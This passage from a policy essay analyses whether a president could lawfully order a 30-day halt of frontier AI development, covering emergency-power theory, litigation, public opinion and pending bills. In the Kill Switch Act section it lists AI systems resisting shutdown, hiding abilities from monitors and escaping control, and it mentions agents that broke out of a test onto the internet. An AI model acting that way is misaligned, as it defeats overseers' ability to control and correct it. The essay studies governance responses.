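If they are right, a halt order might last longer than government lawyers expect. But judges' tendency to defer in a crisis wouldn't justify misleading them. Their deference also depends on trust. Posner and Vermeule find that the Bush administration claimed less power in 2008 than in 2001, partly because it had lost so much credibility in between. If the public caught a president using a pretext to halt AI, the president would lose credibility too, perhaps just before needing it for a second order.

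### The case for staying within the law

The simplest objection is that the president's oath and duty to execute the laws forbid knowingly breaking them. Lincoln answered that a president may have to break one law to save the rest. This argument holds only if the danger is as great as the president believes and breaking the law would reduce it. Officials at the start of an AI emergency might not be sure of either.

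The developer and its staff also have a right to do work that no law forbids, and a president who stops them without authority wrongs them even if the danger is real. They may never recover what they lose. They may also not see why the order was needed, unlike the owner in Locke's example, who could see why the ruler had pulled down his house.

In *The Constitution of Law*, the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus (2006) argues that governments can handle emergencies through law. He distinguishes the rule of law from rule by law, in which officials can point to a statute but face no serious check on what they do under it. He calls a situation with no legal limits a black hole. In a grey hole, some legal limits exist but are so weak that officials can do much as they please. Dyzenhaus thinks grey holes are worse because the procedures make the government's conduct look lawful.

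Dyzenhaus's examples are much harsher than an order to switch off computers. In apartheid South Africa, police held the activist Albie Sachs for interrogation under a law that said nothing about the conditions of detention. The country's highest court refused to let him have books or writing materials, reasoning that the law was meant to put psychological pressure on detainees. Dyzenhaus argues that this ruling encouraged the security forces to think they could torture prisoners with impunity.

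A doubtful halt could still become a mild version of a grey hole. The developer would have lawyers and a hearing, and a judge might rule in its favour. But if an appeals court issued an unexplained administrative stay of that ruling, the systems could stay off for 30 days without any court finding the order lawful. Dyzenhaus wants legislatures to pass emergency laws that judges can enforce. That is good advice for Congress, but it is less help to a president who must respond to the danger immediately under existing statutes.

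Fallon (2013), in *Interpreting Presidential Powers*, proposes that lawyers read the president's powers more generously when the ordinary reading would cause extreme harm. He would have them label such a reading "dirty-handed", meaning justified but regrettable, and not use it as a precedent in ordinary cases. This could give an honest lawyer a way to defend a strained reading of the Defense Production Act. Bradley (2013), responding to Fallon, discusses the worry that governments would use such allowances opportunistically. A president who wants a halt has an obvious motive to call the danger extreme.

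In *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, McCardle (2022) would allow a government to act against the written law in limited circumstances, but only if judges find that the action fits fundamental constitutional principles. A president who arranged for the halt to expire before the judges decided would not meet that condition.

### Gross's model: break the law and admit it

In *Chaos and Rules*, the law professor Oren Gross (2003) gives the fullest account of how an official might break the law responsibly, which he calls the extra-legal measures model. He starts from the claims that emergencies call for extraordinary measures, that constitutional arguments have rarely stopped governments from taking them, and that measures a government passes off as legal tend to stay in the law afterwards. He would therefore keep the law strict and let officials break it openly in extreme cases.

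The model has four steps:

1. Officials decide that the danger is grave enough to justify going outside the law for the public good.
2. They act, and openly admit that the act is illegal and explain why they did it.
3. The public decides afterwards whether to approve, either directly or through its representatives.
4. If the public approves, a legislature might protect the officials from lawsuits, or voters might re-elect them. If it refuses or does nothing, they may face lawsuits, prosecution or impeachment.

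Gross separates the "obvious question" of what to do about the danger from the "tragic question" of whether any available choice is free of serious wrong. Locke treated the two as one question. Halting an AI system might be the right response to the danger and still wrong the developer. Public approval doesn't have to cancel that wrong, and Gross would let the victims claim compensation even if the public forgives the officials.

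His best historical example is a naval captain, George Little. During hostilities with France, Congress had allowed the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams ordered captains to seize ships sailing from them as well. Little captured a Danish ship that had sailed from a French-held port in the Caribbean. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that Adams's order could not make the seizure legal, and Little had to pay the shipowners damages. Congress repaid him in 1807, so he did not bear the cost of acting in good faith, and the limit Congress had set on seizures still stood.

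But Little may well have thought the order he obeyed was lawful, so he is not really an example of someone who openly chose to break the law. Jefferson is a better example. After a British warship attacked the USS *Chesapeake* in 1807, he bought munitions without Congress's approval, then told Congress and asked it to approve the spending. He was less open about the Louisiana Purchase. He admitted that he had gone beyond the Constitution, but in a private letter.

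#### Would the threat of punishment restrain anyone?

Gross thinks officials will hesitate to break the law because they can't be sure the public will forgive them. In 1815 a judge fined General Andrew Jackson $1,000 for defying a court in New Orleans, and Congress didn't repay him for 29 years. Dyzenhaus replies that officials will come to expect forgiveness, and usually be right, so in practice Gross's model gives them permission to break the law.

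Dyzenhaus has the stronger argument about presidents. Besides their immunity from damages suits, presidents have had broad immunity from prosecution for official acts since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. United States* (2024). A second-term president can't run for reelection, and removal by Congress takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The people who carry out the order face more risk, but a president can pardon them for any federal crime, and Gross himself notes that the government almost always covers the damages its employees owe.

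Gross also wrote about violent crises such as wars and terrorist attacks, not economic crises or natural disasters. An AI system that is breaking into power stations might count as a violent crisis, but one that is only improving very fast inside a company's data centre is harder to fit into the model.

### Why admitting the breach undoes the plan

Gross's model is very different from a plan to rely on court delay. To keep a halt in force, government lawyers normally have to tell a judge that the order is lawful, but under the model the president has already said that it isn't.

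The developer's lawyers would quote that admission in their request for a restraining order. A judge could still leave the halt in place because of the danger, much as the Supreme Court let the Navy's sonar training go ahead. But the government would have conceded much of its case before the hearing, and the halt might not last a week.

The developer would also have less reason to obey while it waited, because the threat of prosecution is much weaker once the president has said the order has no legal basis. In most of Gross's examples, officials break the law themselves, by seizing a ship or spending money, but a halt order works only if someone else switches the machines off. A president who admitted the breach might have to request a halt instead, or send federal agents to cut the power.

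The role of the courts has changed as well. Justice Joseph Story wrote in *The Apollon* (1824) that an emergency might justify the executive in acting without legal authority, and that the legislature would then indemnify the officials. A court could decide only whether they had broken the law and, if they had, compensate the victim. The courts in these old cases ruled after the officials had acted, but a modern judge can block a halt on its third day. The president would then have to end the halt or commit a second, more serious breach by defying the court.

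### The same 30-day halt under each view

Suppose the president has concluded that no honest reading of any statute supports the 30-day halt, but still believes that the danger is real.

| View | May the president issue the order? | What the president would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Locke | Yes, if it serves the public good | Very little, unless the people revolt |
| Jefferson | Only if waiting for Congress would mean acting too late | Admit the breach and accept judgment |
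| Lincoln | Yes, if the nation's survival depends on it | Report to Congress and ask it to ratify the halt |
| Posner and Vermeule | They do not settle this, but would expect judges to go along at first | Keep the trust of Congress and the public |
| Dyzenhaus | No | Find a measure that judges can properly supervise |
| Fallon | Only if the danger is so extreme that it changes how lawyers should read the statute | Label the reading as exceptional |
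| McCardle | Only if judges find that it fits fundamental principles | Get a ruling while it still matters |
| Gross | Yes, in an extreme case | Admit the breach, explain it and risk punishment |

Only Locke comes close to excusing a president who cites a statute in bad faith without admitting it. But he was writing about a country where no court could overrule the king on such a matter.

### "We will obey the final ruling"

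Defenders of a doubtful order can reply that it does not defy the courts, because a judge is free to block it at any time. If the judge hears the evidence and refuses a restraining order, the court has decided that the halt should continue for now. The government then obeys the final ruling, whatever it is.

Promising to obey the court is a good defence for an official who believes the order is lawful or thinks the question is open, but a bad one for an official who knows the order is unlawful. If the ruling comes on day 40 of a 30-day halt, the government gives up nothing by obeying it, and the plan worked only because the ruling came too late. Someone who takes a neighbour's car for a month and promises to return it as soon as a court says so may be respecting the court but is still wronging the neighbour.

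The government's conduct in the lawsuit would show whether officials want a real ruling or only the delay. Officials who want a ruling would agree to the fastest possible schedule and show the judge their secret evidence on the first day. If they lost, they would ask for a stay only on grounds they believed. Officials who want only the delay would argue over which court should hear the case, hold back evidence, and reissue the order under another statute after losing.

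A government that is honest with the court could still gain useful time. In the earlier example of a halt that lasts its full term, the judge reads the classified evidence on the fourth day and lets the halt continue until the injunction on 17 March. If the government has been truthful, nobody can fairly accuse it of gaining those two weeks by deception. But it has to accept that the judge might instead end the halt on the fourth day.

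### Conditions for a defensible breach

Several of the writers who would allow some emergency action outside the ordinary rules set similar conditions for it, though they disagree about much else. The conditions below also draw on the law professor Bruce Ackerman, whose proposals Dyzenhaus describes and criticises. Ackerman's support is indirect because he was designing lawful emergency powers, not excusing illegal ones.

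- The breach must be necessary. Jefferson's example of the Floridas gives a practical test: the president must be unable to get lawful authority before the chance to prevent the harm has gone. A general fear about the pace of AI would fail it, and so would an emergency that officials had watched developing for months without asking Congress for help.
- The president must be open about it. Both Jefferson and Gross require this, though Jefferson did not always manage it. For a halt, it means publishing the lawyers' real advice along with as much of the technical evidence as is safe to release.
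- The order must be short and have a fixed end. Ackerman would have the legislature renew an emergency at short intervals, with a larger majority each time. A president who halts AI for 30 days should not be able to extend the order alone.
- Congress must get to decide quickly. Truman reported the steel seizure to Congress the next day. Lincoln, by contrast, called Congress into session 80 days ahead, which would be useless for a 30-day halt. The president should send Congress a bill on the first day and, since Gross does not treat silence as approval, end the halt if Congress has not passed it within a week or so.
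- The government must compensate the people it stops. Gross, Story and Ackerman all support some form of this. A president who admits that a halt is illegal may accidentally weaken the developer's claim, because courts have allowed compensation for unlawful acts partly on the ground that officials acted in good faith. The bill should therefore include the money.

A president who met all five conditions could not count on more than a few days unless Congress voted for more.

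## What would such an order do to later AI rules and to limits on presidents?

A halt order can weaken the law it relied on if it loses in court, and if it wins, later presidents may use the same power with less reason. Either way, officials could use such an order against a company they dislike. It is less clear that the public would punish a president for acting alone.

### Losing the statute

A court defeat for one order can count against later rules issued under other laws. When the Supreme Court ruled against the eviction ban in August 2021, it read the 1944 health law as covering measures that act directly on a disease. Less than five months later, the justices cited that ruling when they blocked the vaccine-or-test rule, which rested on a different statute.

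In April 2022 Kathryn Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, relied on the same ruling to strike down the CDC's order to wear masks on planes, trains and buses. Masks on a crowded plane are much more closely related to the spread of disease than unpaid rent is, but Mizelle reasoned that "sanitation" in the 1944 law meant cleaning, and that masks don't clean anything. She also faulted the CDC for skipping public comment, so the order might have failed anyway. The government appealed but never asked for a stay, and the mask rule did not come back.

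A president who used the Defense Production Act to shut down a model would take a similar risk. If the Supreme Court held that Title I lets the government direct goods towards defence but never restrict what a company does with its own goods, a later president could lose the option of allocating chips away from a developer that had failed a safety test, which is easier to defend legally than a shutdown.

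Losing a case over export controls might do even more harm. If a court held that using a model remotely is never an export, the Commerce Department could not use those controls to stop a foreign military from renting access to an AI system that is good at hacking until Congress passed something like the Remote Access Security Act. Drafting an order in haste adds to the risk. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly Shaky*, thought Lutnick had drafted the June letter so badly that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

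Still, a 30-day order may set little precedent. A district judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and if the order expires during an appeal, the appeals court may erase the ruling. An appeals court did this to Judge Mizelle's decision in 2023. Lasting damage comes mainly from cases that reach the higher courts, and the government can limit that damage by accepting an early defeat. But a government that wants to prolong the halt will appeal, which makes a damaging precedent more likely.

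### Losing the judges' trust

Courts normally presume that officials act honestly and for the reasons they give. This presumption is especially useful to a government with secret evidence, but it has limits. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the first Trump administration's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said the question would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that this explanation seemed contrived, and the administration dropped the question.

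The June 2026 directive had a similar weakness. Officials spoke publicly about the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, but Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence and did not mention cybersecurity. Both reasons could be true, since foreign spies might use the bypass, but a judge could fairly have asked which one led to the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that no such review was required.

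It is hard to show that one misleading order makes judges doubt the government's next claim of an emergency. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic a month after Judge Lin had rejected the government's account of it. Judges may come to distrust particular officials more than emergency claims in general. That would still matter for AI, because the same few departments would probably return to court with further secret test results.

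### Would the public object?

Survey experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people mind a president acting alone. In *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, the political scientists Reeves and Rogowski described three invented presidential candidates to about 1,700 American adults. One candidate wanted to legalise medical marijuana, another to cut corporate taxes and the third to send troops to Eastern Europe. Some people read that the candidates would work with Congress, others read that they would act without it, and a control group read nothing about how the candidates would pursue their policies.

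People who read that a candidate would act alone were 5 to 16 percentage points less likely than the control group to support him, and 16 to 22 points less likely to think he respected the rule of law. The effect was largest among people who agreed with the policy. In a later study, *Unilateral Inaction* (2022), Reeves and Rogowski found that people preferred even the status quo to a president acting alone. This matters for a halt order because the alternative may be to do nothing.

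In *When it comes to executive actions, Americans’ partisan and policy preferences trump constitutional concerns*, Christenson and Kriner (2016) found almost no loss of public support when a president acted without Congress. They told people about President Obama's plan to cap student loan payments. Support was 73% when he pursued it through Congress and 71% when he acted alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Republicans liked the plan much less than Democrats did, but neither group cared how he pursued it.

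The candidates' names may explain much of the disagreement. Reeves and Rogowski left out party labels to keep feelings about real politicians from interfering, but this also left people with little to judge except the policy and the procedure. Most voters would already like or dislike a president who issued a real halt order, so the student loan result is probably the better guide.

People may care even less about procedure in an emergency. For *Executive Power in Crisis* (2021), Lowande and Rogowski surveyed more than 8,000 adults on 30 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They asked about 11 possible policies, including a ban on travel between states, and randomly described each as either a law or an executive order. The description made no difference to support, even in the places with the most cases.

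A president might lose more public approval by failing than by acting alone. In *Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking*, Goehring and Lowande showed 4,350 people a Trump or Obama policy on one of 15 topics. A week later, they contacted about half of them again and told them whether the policy had worked. They found no penalty for acting alone, but approval of the president's handling of the issue was 6 points lower if the policy had failed, and no higher if it had succeeded. A halt that a judge blocks on the third day would look like a failure, even if engineers had used those days well.

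Legal doubt may reduce support for the order before any judge rules. In *The Specter of Supreme Court Criticism*, Christenson and Kriner (2017) ran two experiments and found that even speculation about a court challenge can reduce support. Boston University's *Profs Kriner & Christenson on Unilateral Action in AJPS* describes five more of their experiments, which found that objections from Congress can do the same. A frontier developer would publicize both the possible court challenge and any objections from Congress.

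The public might also doubt that there was an emergency. In May 2026, Verasight's *Most Americans say a terrorist attack justifies declaring a national emergency* found that 80% of Americans thought a terrorist attack would justify declaring one, but only 40% thought a financial crisis would. It could be hard to explain why a dangerous AI system that had not yet hurt anyone was an emergency.

None of these experiments measured trust in later AI rules. They suggest that a legally doubtful halt could lose a president some support, especially if it failed, but they are weak evidence that it would turn the public against AI regulation.

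### Choosing whom to stop

Without a clear legal standard, officials could halt AI development at a company that criticizes them and spare a friendlier company with an equally capable system. They could also hold back the market leader for a month while a rival caught up.

The June directive raised this suspicion at once. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over measures that Judge Lin later found to be punishment for public criticism. Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. David Sacks denied that the directive had anything to do with the earlier dispute, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026).

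Officials also cited security concerns when they dealt with OpenAI two weeks later, which is evidence that they weren't simply acting on a grudge against Anthropic. But they sent OpenAI a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. When the limits on GPT-5.6 ended in July, a White House official disputed that the administration had cleared the model, saying OpenAI did not need permission (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Outsiders could hardly tell what rule applied to either company.

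In their letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), the four House members asked Lutnick questions that would help expose favouritism:

- Do other models, including freely downloadable ones, have the same dangerous ability?
- Has the department tested all of them against the same standard?
- Did it ask the company to fix the problem first, and show it the evidence?
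- Will other developers receive similar letters?

A president could answer most of these objections in the halt order itself. Singling out one company can be fair, because the first system able to drive an intelligence explosion may well belong to a single developer. If officials had also tested rival companies' systems, they could show why they stopped only that developer.

A statute would not remove the risk of favouritism either. Two days before the directive, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for a legal power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to protect its dominance. But if Congress writes the standard into law, a judge can at least check whether officials have applied it evenly.

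### What the critics of the June directive wanted

Many of the directive's critics wanted the government to have some power over dangerous models. On 14 June more than 100 cybersecurity experts, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the directive, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders needed them. They also asked for an open and scientific process for judging AI risks in future. AI Village, a security group that helped draft the letter, accepted in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that states have a right to regulate AI companies.

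Anthropic took much the same position. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Amodei's proposal would require outside testing of the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would let the government block releases only for those risks and include safeguards against political favouritism.

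The directive therefore put the government in conflict with people whose support it would need for later AI rules. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, notes that one of the four House members, Republican Jay Obernolte, had released his own package of AI regulations that month. The experts who signed the open letter may be slower to believe the next official warning about a model. But there is little sign that the episode turned any of them against regulation, and they mainly asked for clearer rules.

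It also damaged trust abroad. A week earlier, President Trump had issued a national security memorandum insisting that no company should be able to cut off an AI system that American forces depend on. As Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes, the government then made Anthropic cut off America's allies. Trump refused the British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo. A ruling that the directive was lawful would not have reassured these governments. A president who later wanted other countries to join a pause would have to ask some of the same governments.

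### Jackson's loaded weapon

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen who had stayed in a part of California from which the army had excluded people of Japanese ancestry. Justice Jackson, who later set out the three categories of presidential power, argued in dissent that an unconstitutional military order usually lasts no longer than the emergency, but that a court which approves the order makes the principle behind it permanent. The principle then "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official who can plausibly claim an urgent need.

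Jackson's reasoning about precedent applies here too, although switching off computers is a far smaller wrong than forcing people from their homes because of their ancestry. By that reasoning, a court victory for the president looks more dangerous than a defeat. If judges stretched a statute to uphold a halt in a real emergency, a later president could cite the ruling as grounds for stopping a developer whose chatbot had embarrassed the government.

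*Korematsu* also shows the risk of judges relying on the government's account of a danger. In 1984 a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction after finding that the government had knowingly withheld relevant information from the courts.

An order that no court reviews can also become a template for later ones. Gizmodo noted that the government could use the June directive's reasoning to require licences across the industry. Reason argued that Executive Order 14409's promise not to impose licensing means little if officials can suddenly restrict any model after its release.

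#### Emergencies that did not end

The national emergencies that Roosevelt declared for the bank holiday of March 1933 and Truman declared for the Korean War in 1950 both stayed legally in force until 1978. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson relied on Truman's emergency to restrict American companies' investments abroad.

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop this. Under the act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and each house is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it. The act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress could not use this kind of power, known as a legislative veto, so Congress now needs either the president's agreement or a two-thirds majority in both houses. In 2019 it voted twice to end President Trump's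 emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

Presidents now routinely renew emergency declarations. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it for more than four decades. Around 50 emergencies were in force by the end of 2025, including ten that President Trump had declared that year.

For most of the period from 1994 to 2018, presidents used emergency powers to keep export controls in force. Congress had let the export law lapse, so presidents declared an emergency under IEEPA and renewed it every year. This preserved useful rules, but it also let Congress put off replacing the law for more than two decades.

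Most of the long-running emergencies support foreign sanctions that Congress broadly accepts, so their number alone doesn't prove abuse. A halt with a fixed 30-day limit would also be harder to prolong quietly. But the Defense Production Act and the export-control act don't generally require a declared emergency, so a president who used them would not have to renew one each year unless Congress adopted the House committee's stricter version of Title I.

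### Which costs depend on the legal doubt?

| Cost | Does a weaker legal basis make it worse? | Does it remain if courts uphold the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Courts narrow the statute | Yes, because the government is likelier to lose | No, they may widen it |
| Judges trust officials less | Yes, especially if officials hid their doubts | Only if the evidence later proves misleading |
| The public trusts the president less | Probably a little | Yes, if the halt seems to have failed |
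| Officials choose targets unfairly | Yes, because the standard is unclear | Yes |
| Allies trust American AI less | Probably not much | Yes, if the halt cuts them off |
| Later presidents copy the order | Not clearly, since a likely defeat may discourage them | Yes, and more easily |

Officials who know the order is unlawful could make it harder to copy by admitting the breach, as Gross's extra-legal measures model requires.

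### What defenders can answer

Presidents already issue legally doubtful orders so often that one more would add little to the general habit. It could matter more for AI, where the practice began only in 2026 and officials, companies and judges are still working out what to expect from each other.

A defeat in court can also push Congress to act. In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that President George W. Bush's military trials for terrorism suspects were unlawful. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the president could go back to Congress for the authority, and less than four months later Congress passed a law allowing such trials. But that law also stripped detainees of the right to challenge their detention in court, which the Supreme Court held unconstitutional in 2008. Congress may write a hurried law that gives the president too much power, or it may do nothing, as it did after the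 Court ended the eviction ban.

The best answer is that an AI catastrophe would damage lawful government too. In Lowande and Rogowski's pandemic survey, about 36% of people supported delaying the 2020 election and 32% supported dissolving Congress until its members could meet safely. Without a comparison from normal times, we can't tell how much the pandemic raised those numbers. But they are high enough to suggest frightened people might accept far worse than a 30-day halt.

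The strength of this answer depends on whether the halt would make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a catastrophe would do 50 times as much damage to lawful government as a legally doubtful order (the figure is invented). Counting only that damage, the order is worth issuing if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. A halt that lets engineers fix a known fault might do that, but one that a judge blocks after two days, before anything is repaired, almost certainly would not.

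## Could the same time be bought lawfully?

As of December 2026, the only clearly lawful way to stop AI development within a day is to persuade the developer to agree. No statute clearly lets officials order a halt, and a court would want evidence before stopping anyone. This strengthens the case for a doubtful order, which depends on officials having no better option. That case would be weaker if Congress passed one of the bills its members have written this year.

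### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. Under the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the department could act after a "covered incident", which means that a system has:

- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
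- done something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in damage;
- hidden an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- escaped control, for example by pursuing a goal nobody intended or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

Before issuing an order, the department would have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, but not a judge. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill sets no date on which an order expires. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $600 million over 30 days, compared with a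 maximum fine of $10,000 under Title I of the Defense Production Act.

An order under this bill would take effect as fast as a legally doubtful one and would probably last longer. The company could no longer argue that Congress never gave anyone the power to issue it. It would have to show that no covered incident had happened or that the response was disproportionate. The case would go to the court that took 28 days to refuse Anthropic a stay.

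But the bill is poorly suited to an intelligence explosion. It covers a company only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new model that has not been released has earned nothing. Homeland Security could widen the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule, but it could not change the list of incidents. A system that speeds up research exactly as its developer wants has not caused any incident on that list. The bill also doesn't mention training. A president who used it to stop a training run would again be stretching a statute, though not as far.

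The list also leaves out anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July break-in at Hugging Face began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The department might answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that this one stopped being controlled once the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that the exercise was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress should probably settle this before it votes, since several of the worst incidents of 2026 began in tests.

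In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress starts in January. If that fails, sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would be well placed to do so, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November and will control the House from January.

### Stronger federal bills, and a narrower one

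*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

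The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, comes closest to creating a power to halt development. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew, or require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research, which the Kill Switch Act does not cover.

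Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. That clause matters more than the rest of the bill for a president who wants to gain 30 days.

Anthropic has proposed a bill that would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company had been circulating the bill confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

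Going to a judge first can be quick. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets a president ask a federal court to suspend a strike or lockout for up to 80 days if it threatens national health or safety. President George W. Bush used the Act on 8 October 2002 to reopen the West Coast ports, and a judge granted his request the same day. Truman could have used it in 1952, but he seized the steel mills instead.

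The standard of proof is a bigger obstacle than having to go to a judge. It is hard to prove that a danger is "imminent" when the government fears that a system will build a dangerous successor in three weeks, especially if experts disagree about the test results. The government might lose cases in which it was right to worry. But an order that met this standard would be difficult to overturn, because a court would already have reviewed the evidence and agreed.

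### California's proposal

California may act before Congress. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement. An immediate shutdown would presumably come before a court reviewed it. The governor's summary does not define an emergency, limit how long a shutdown could last or describe how a company could challenge one.

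These are recommendations, so they give nobody any power yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

A California shutdown law would reach most of the leading American developers, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based there. But it would face constitutional objections that a federal law would not. A developer could argue that one state was controlling a national industry, or interfering with defence and foreign policy.

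Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress should be the one to act, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Rubenstein (2026) thinks in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have an opportunity, and even a moral duty, to protect people unless Congress acts. For a halt, the federal argument is stronger in principle, because the evidence may be classified and rivals in other states and countries need to stop too. But it gives states little reason to wait if Congress never passes a law.

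Congress could also take this power away from the states. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November outline would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

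### Asking a court to stop the companies

A state or a private group can ask a judge to order a halt under existing laws. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, did this on 28 September, when he asked a state court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. The motion cites the Hugging Face break-in and several other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He also makes the unusual argument that OpenAI has publicly endorsed the restriction and asked the government "to tie them to the mast".

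OpenAI says it had already paused its most advanced training when Florida filed. It resumed three days later, a choice that a court order would have taken away.

Nagle (2026) reported in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* that on 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to freeze frontier development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and want the judge to treat recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence as unlawful business practices. The complaint quotes the companies' executives on the dangers.

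No defendant had responded by 13 November, and no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims. Florida's motion had apparently not stopped OpenAI's work after six weeks, because the nonprofits would have had little reason to ask for a freeze at the company if Florida had already won one.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state blames inadequate safeguards for the Hugging Face attack and says the attack was foreseeable.

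#### Harder to get, longer to last

A halt order keeps the systems off while the judge decides, whereas a lawsuit lets the developer keep working until the judge is persuaded to stop it. Every delay in a lawsuit therefore helps the developer.

The plaintiffs also need a law that the developer has broken or is about to break. No statute forbids training a very capable model, so the nonprofits have to argue that doing so is an unfair business practice. Private plaintiffs who sue under the law on such practices must show that they lost money or property as a result. They also don't have the companies' test results, at least until the judge orders the companies to hand over documents. Florida has more power to investigate, but a county judge there may hesitate to decide what engineers in California can build.

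Once a judge has weighed the evidence and granted an injunction, an appeals court will usually leave it in place unless the judge misread the law or was clearly unreasonable. A company that ignores the injunction is generally in contempt even if the judge was wrong. The injunction can stay in force until the end of the trial, which may be a year or more away.

In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that orders someone to do something, but not one that only forbids an act. A ban on further training should therefore stay in force during an appeal. But the companies would presumably argue that the ban should be suspended because it requires them to shut down a project already under way.

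### A halt by agreement

The frontier companies have said they want to slow down together. Perez recounts that in July, 1,293 of their employees called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

Amodei's plan for outside evaluators and shared checkpoints followed in September, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to accepting the evaluators. If the companies carry this out, it could supply independent evidence about a particular system before a crisis starts, which is what an emergency order most needs. But Perez notes that the proposals concern the pace of development and don't specify how anyone would stop a system already running.

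Unlike an order, a voluntary pause can begin within an hour, needs no statute, and gives a court nothing to strike down. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show that companies will sometimes pause alone. But a company pausing voluntarily decides when to pause and when to resume, and it will watch its rivals while deciding. A joint pause, which Altman discussed in talks in September, was therefore the right aim.

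Rival companies that agree to halt AI development also risk breaking antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act partly addresses this risk by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. Approval involves several procedural steps, so officials would need to start well before an emergency.

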